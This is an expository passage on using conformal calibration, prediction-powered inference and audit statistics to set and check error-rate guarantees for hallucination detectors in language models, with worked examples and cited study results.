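A developer can also use a random sample of trusted labels to set a detector's cut-off so that its error rate has a guaranteed limit. This works whether the developer trained the detector on comparisons, which do not determine a cut-off, or on edits, unlabelled outputs or another model's verdicts.

### A cut-off from 99 hallucinations

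Statisticians call the method conformal calibration. Suppose experts have found 99 hallucinations in a random sample of a model's outputs, and the developer has not trained the detector on them. The detector gives each hallucination a suspicion score, and the developer sets the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score. The detector then flags every statement that scores at or above the cut-off.

A new hallucination from the same population as the other 99 is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by score. The detector misses it only if it is among the ten lowest, so the chance of a miss is 10 per cent. Ties can only lower this chance, because the detector flags a statement that scores exactly the cut-off.

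With n labelled hallucinations and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. A miss rate of at most 10 per cent requires at least nine labelled hallucinations, because with fewer, k is 0 and the detector has to flag everything. A limit of 5 per cent requires at least 19, and a limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99.

The correction for sample size matters when labels are scarce. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) set cut-offs meant to catch 90 per cent of citations that do not support the claim beside them. With 25 calibration examples, a cut-off taken directly from the sample's percentiles caught 85 per cent of new cases, while the conformal cut-off caught 92 per cent. The gap closed at about 200 examples.

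The 10 per cent limit applies to the average miss rate over the samples of 99 that the developer might have drawn. For 95 per cent of such samples, the real miss rate lies between about 5 and 16 per cent. A buyer who wants 95 per cent confidence that this particular detector misses at most 10 per cent needs a stricter cut-off, at the fifth lowest score instead of the tenth. This guarantee requires at least 29 hallucinations.

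### False alarms and whole answers

This calculation uses no true statements, so it puts no limit on false alarms. A detector that gives random scores gets the same guarantee and flags about 90 per cent of true statements.

Limiting false alarms requires statements labelled true. If a detector has 99 of them and flags only statements that score above the tenth highest, it has at most a 10 per cent chance of flagging a new true statement. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) obtains a bound of this kind from prompts that did not lead to hallucinations.

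The two limits may require different cut-offs, say 0.4 for misses and 0.6 for false alarms. The developer can then pass statements that score below 0.4, flag those above 0.6 and send the rest to an expert. With a worse detector, more statements fall between the two cut-offs.

A developer can also use unlabelled outputs to limit the false alarm rate. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes calibrating on them when hallucinations are rare. For example, suppose the detector flags 10 per cent of all outputs and at least 95 per cent of outputs are true. Even if every flagged output is true, the detector flags at most 10/95, or 10.5 per cent, of the true ones. The developer needs to know only a lower limit on the share of outputs that are true. This method can't limit the rate of misses, because the flagged outputs could include all the hallucinations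 or none of them.

Someone who reads a whole biography may want it to contain no unflagged hallucinations. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced a guarantee of this kind in 2024. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes how the method splits an answer into claims, gives each claim a risk score and keeps only the claims that score below a cut-off. For calibration, each labelled answer contributes one number, which is the lowest risk score among its hallucinations, or infinity if it has none. With 99 labelled answers and the cut-off at the tenth lowest number, at most 10 per cent of new answers keep a hallucination. But every claim needs a label and each answer counts as only one example, so 99 biographies of 25 claims each take 2,475 labels.

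### What breaks the guarantee

The proof requires new hallucinations to resemble those used for calibration. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of hallucinations in biographies and 30 per cent in legal answers. If 80 per cent of hallucinations are in biographies and the rest are in legal answers, the detector misses 10 per cent overall. If users start asking more legal questions and the proportions reverse, it misses 25 per cent. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) presents a method intended to adapt the cut-off to such changes, again with only hallucinations as calibration examples.

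Goo and colleagues calibrated on claims paired with the wrong passage from the same paper, which were easy to detect. A cut-off that caught 90 per cent of these caught only 37 per cent of the unsupported claims in a separate, human-labelled collection. A cut-off set for 98 per cent caught 61 per cent. Calibrating on harder examples restored the guarantee but meant more citations to review. Similarly, if a developer calibrated on inserted errors, or on hallucinations that users had complained about, the guarantee would cover only errors as easy to detect as those.

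The population that a guarantee covers also includes the model's settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets. It changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the quantization, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated how reliable the guarantees would be after such a change.

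Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated a cut-off on 50 examples from GPT-4 and used it to filter claims from small open models. The share of answers with only true claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers. An empty answer counts as factual under this guarantee, so a developer also has to report how many answers still contain claims.

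Reusing data causes a less visible failure. A detector usually gives higher scores to hallucinations it has trained on than to new ones, so calibrating on its training data sets the cut-off too high. Picking the best of many detectors on the same 99 examples has a similar effect, as does changing the rule after calibration. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) calibrated one filter to leave at most 15 per cent of important omissions from medical summaries undetected, then added a second filter without recalibrating. The undetected share rose to between 19 and 50 per cent, depending on the dataset.

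Finally, a guarantee covers only what the calibration labels count as errors. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) estimates that its automatic labels miss about one unsupported claim in three, so its answers may be less factual than it reports. Bedi and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels with a method meant to leave an unflagged hallucination in at most 15 per cent of documents. On summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, the real figure was 12.2 per cent with the original labels and 14.7 per cent after they removed the labels from a random fifth of the hallucinations. Removing labels from hallucinations that the detector also found unsuspicious did more harm, and the figure reached 27.1 per cent on hospital discharge summaries.

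### Can weak feedback set the cut-off?

An annotator might know only that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911 or 1921. In *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2022) study partial labels like this one, which give a set of candidates certain to include the right answer. They ask whether a system calibrated only on partial labels can return a set of answers that contains the right one 90 per cent of the time, whatever the population.

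It can do so only by giving up most of an answer's usefulness. The theorem shows that, on average over questions, the system must include each candidate in the annotator's set with a probability of at least 90 per cent. If every set has two candidates, the system must return at least 1.8 answers on average. This is because the partial labels would be the same whichever candidate was right. The impossibility result for fallible checkers holds for the same reason.

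Applied to hallucinations, the theorem gives these limits for a 90 per cent guarantee:

| Feedback | What it leaves open | What the detector must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled output | True or false | Answer "could be either" for at least 80% of outputs |
| Unordered pair | Which statement is the true one | Leave this open for at least 80% of pairs |
| Ordered comparison, if nobody prefers a false statement to a true one | Both true, both false, or only the preferred one true | Leave open at least 2.7 of the three possibilities on average |

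Cauchois and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee is possible, in which the system succeeds if its set contains at least one of the annotator's candidates. Returning only "1921" succeeds because the annotator allowed it, while returning only "1931" fails. For unordered pairs, a detector that reverses every verdict always succeeds, and for unlabelled outputs any verdict succeeds. This guarantee limits how often the detector contradicts the feedback, but the detector can still be wrong about most hallucinations.

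Calibration can also assume the worst about each partial label. Javanmardi, Sale and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data* that this keeps the full guarantee, but noted that it usually returns needlessly large sets. For a detector with 99 unordered pairs, the method means taking the lower score in each pair and setting the cut-off at the tenth lowest of these. A hallucination never scores below the lower score in its pair, so the detector misses at most 10 per cent of new hallucinations. However, if the detector ranks every pair correctly, the lower scores all belong to true statements, so it flags about 90 per cent of similar true statements.

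Using the higher score in each pair would avoid these false alarms, but it relies on the detector to give the false statement the higher score, and Javanmardi and colleagues offer no guarantee for this method. They do offer a guarantee for the average of the two scores, provided that the hallucination always scores at least as high as its partner.

These results are consistent with the formula that recovers error rates from random comparisons. The formula assumes a known base rate and a particular way of drawing the pairs, while Cauchois and colleagues allow any population and any partial labels that contain the truth.

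### Combining many verdicts with a few audits

Weak verdicts are more useful for estimating how often a model hallucinates. Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of them with a small random audit. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

estimated hallucination rate = share the judge flags − (judge's verdict − true label, averaged over the audit)

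Suppose a judge flags 2,000 of 10,000 outputs, or 20 per cent, as hallucinations. Experts audit another 300 random outputs and find that the judge flagged 26 true ones and missed 9 hallucinations. The judge therefore flagged 17 more outputs than there were hallucinations, or 5.7 per cent of the 300. Subtracting this from 20 per cent gives an estimated hallucination rate of 14.3 per cent.

The estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is. The developer doesn't need to know the judge's error rates beforehand, because the audit measures their combined effect on the same population. But the verdicts may not make the estimate any more precise. The table gives the 95 per cent margin of error for 300 audits and 10,000 verdicts when one output in seven is a hallucination:

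| Judge | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No judge, audits only | ±4.0 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 20% | ±4.9 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | ±3.9 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | ±1.9 |

With the best of these judges, 300 audits are as informative as about 1,300 would be without a judge. The judge in the example adds almost no precision to the estimate, and the worst one reduces it. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025), which applies the method to a system that answers questions from documents, describes a remedy called power tuning. Power tuning gives the judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, so that a poor judge has little effect on the estimate.

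### An audit that finds no errors

Suppose experts check 300 random answers and find no hallucinations. If the real rate were h, the chance of this result would be (1 − h)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when h is 0.99 per cent. The developer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. When an audit finds no errors, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of answers checked. A limit of 5 per cent requires checking 59 answers, and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995. If the audit finds one error, a limit of 1 per cent requires 473 answers instead of 299.

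This arithmetic assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they notice only half, the same clean audit of 300 answers puts the real rate below about 2 per cent.

A developer can audit the answers that a detector has passed to estimate what share of them are hallucinations. The miss rate is the share of all hallucinations that the detector passed, and it can be much higher. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 10 of which are hallucinations, and the detector passes 990 answers, including 9 of the hallucinations. Less than 1 per cent of the passed answers are hallucinations, but the detector missed 90 per cent of the hallucinations.

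### Results on language models

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, calibrated a detector that measures how closely an answer matches its source documents. The results depended on the kind of error:

| Study and data | Calibration examples | Target | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha, answers swapped between questions | About 600 hallucinations | Catch 95% | 95.8% | No false alarms |
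| Sinha, errors written by ChatGPT | About 600 hallucinations | Catch 95% | 94.5% | Every faithful answer flagged |
| Goo and colleagues, citations | Up to 1,375 unsupported citations | Catch 90% | 90% on similar cases, 37% on harder ones | 2.5% to 6.1% of citations flagged |
| Bedi and colleagues, medical summaries | 86 to 350 documents | Unflagged hallucination in at most 15% of documents | 5.7% to 12.8% | 8% to 24% of sentences flagged |

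On errors written by ChatGPT, Sinha's detector met its target but flagged too many faithful answers to be useful. Even when it had to catch only 80 per cent of hallucinations, it flagged 90 per cent of faithful answers, whereas flagging answers at random would meet the same target with 80 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge without calibration, caught 67 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flagged only 7 per cent of faithful answers. Calibration controls how many hallucinations a detector misses, but reducing false alarms requires a better score.

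The citation figures look cheap partly because the cut-off came from the easy examples.

Bedi and colleagues also compared scorers at the same limit. On two of their five datasets, GPT-5-mini had to flag about 14 per cent of summary sentences, while the small model Qwen3.5-4B had to flag all of them. Rejecting whole summaries instead of flagging sentences would have lost 28 to 84 per cent of the summaries. GPT-5 supplied the calibration labels, so the team checked the cut-offs against two clinicians' labels on 46 documents. The detector had flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88 per cent) that the clinicians marked as hallucinated, though the team had also used most of these documents for calibration.

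### Labels for training and labels for calibration

The number of labels needed for training depends on the detector. Belikova and Rykov note that among detectors that need labels, classifiers on hidden states need fairly few and fine-tuned text detectors need many more. In the experiments described earlier, training sets ranged from the 32 labelled answers used for the separator vector to the 74,285 automatically made examples used by Kovács and colleagues.

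The number of labels needed for calibration depends only on the limit on the error rate and the confidence required, so it is the same whatever the detector's size. Calibration labels must be trustworthy, recent and drawn at random from the outputs the detector will check, whereas training can tolerate random mistakes and unusual examples.

Random drawing is expensive when hallucinations are rare. The table shows how many outputs experts would have to label, on average, to find enough hallucinations:

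| Guarantee | Hallucinations needed | Outputs to label if 10% are false | Outputs to label if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses at most 10% on average, bare minimum | 9 | 90 | 450 |
| Misses at most 10% with 95% confidence, bare minimum | 29 | 290 | 1,450 |
| Misses at most 10% on average, as in the worked example | 99 | 990 | 4,950 |

With the minimum number of labels, the cut-off is the lowest score in the sample, so one hallucination with an unusually low score can make the detector flag almost everything. More labels mainly reduce this unnecessary flagging. Bedi and colleagues saw this effect in their system for finding omissions in summaries of medical conversations. With 15 calibration documents, the system could give no guarantee and had to show clinicians the whole source, about 51 sentences. With 25 documents it showed 34 sentences, and with 75 it showed about 17.

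Unlabelled outputs may help when few labelled ones are available. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) uses labelled examples to estimate the calibration scores that unlabelled ones would receive if they were labelled, so it still needs some labels.

If 10 per cent of a model's outputs are false, a random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs contains about 100 hallucinations and 900 true statements. That is enough to set one cut-off for misses and another for false alarms, and to estimate the hallucination rate to within about 2 percentage points. The developer can't also train the detector on these labels, and has to label a new sample when the model changes. A company that replaces its model four times a year would need about 4,000 calibration labels a year, even if it never retrained the detector.
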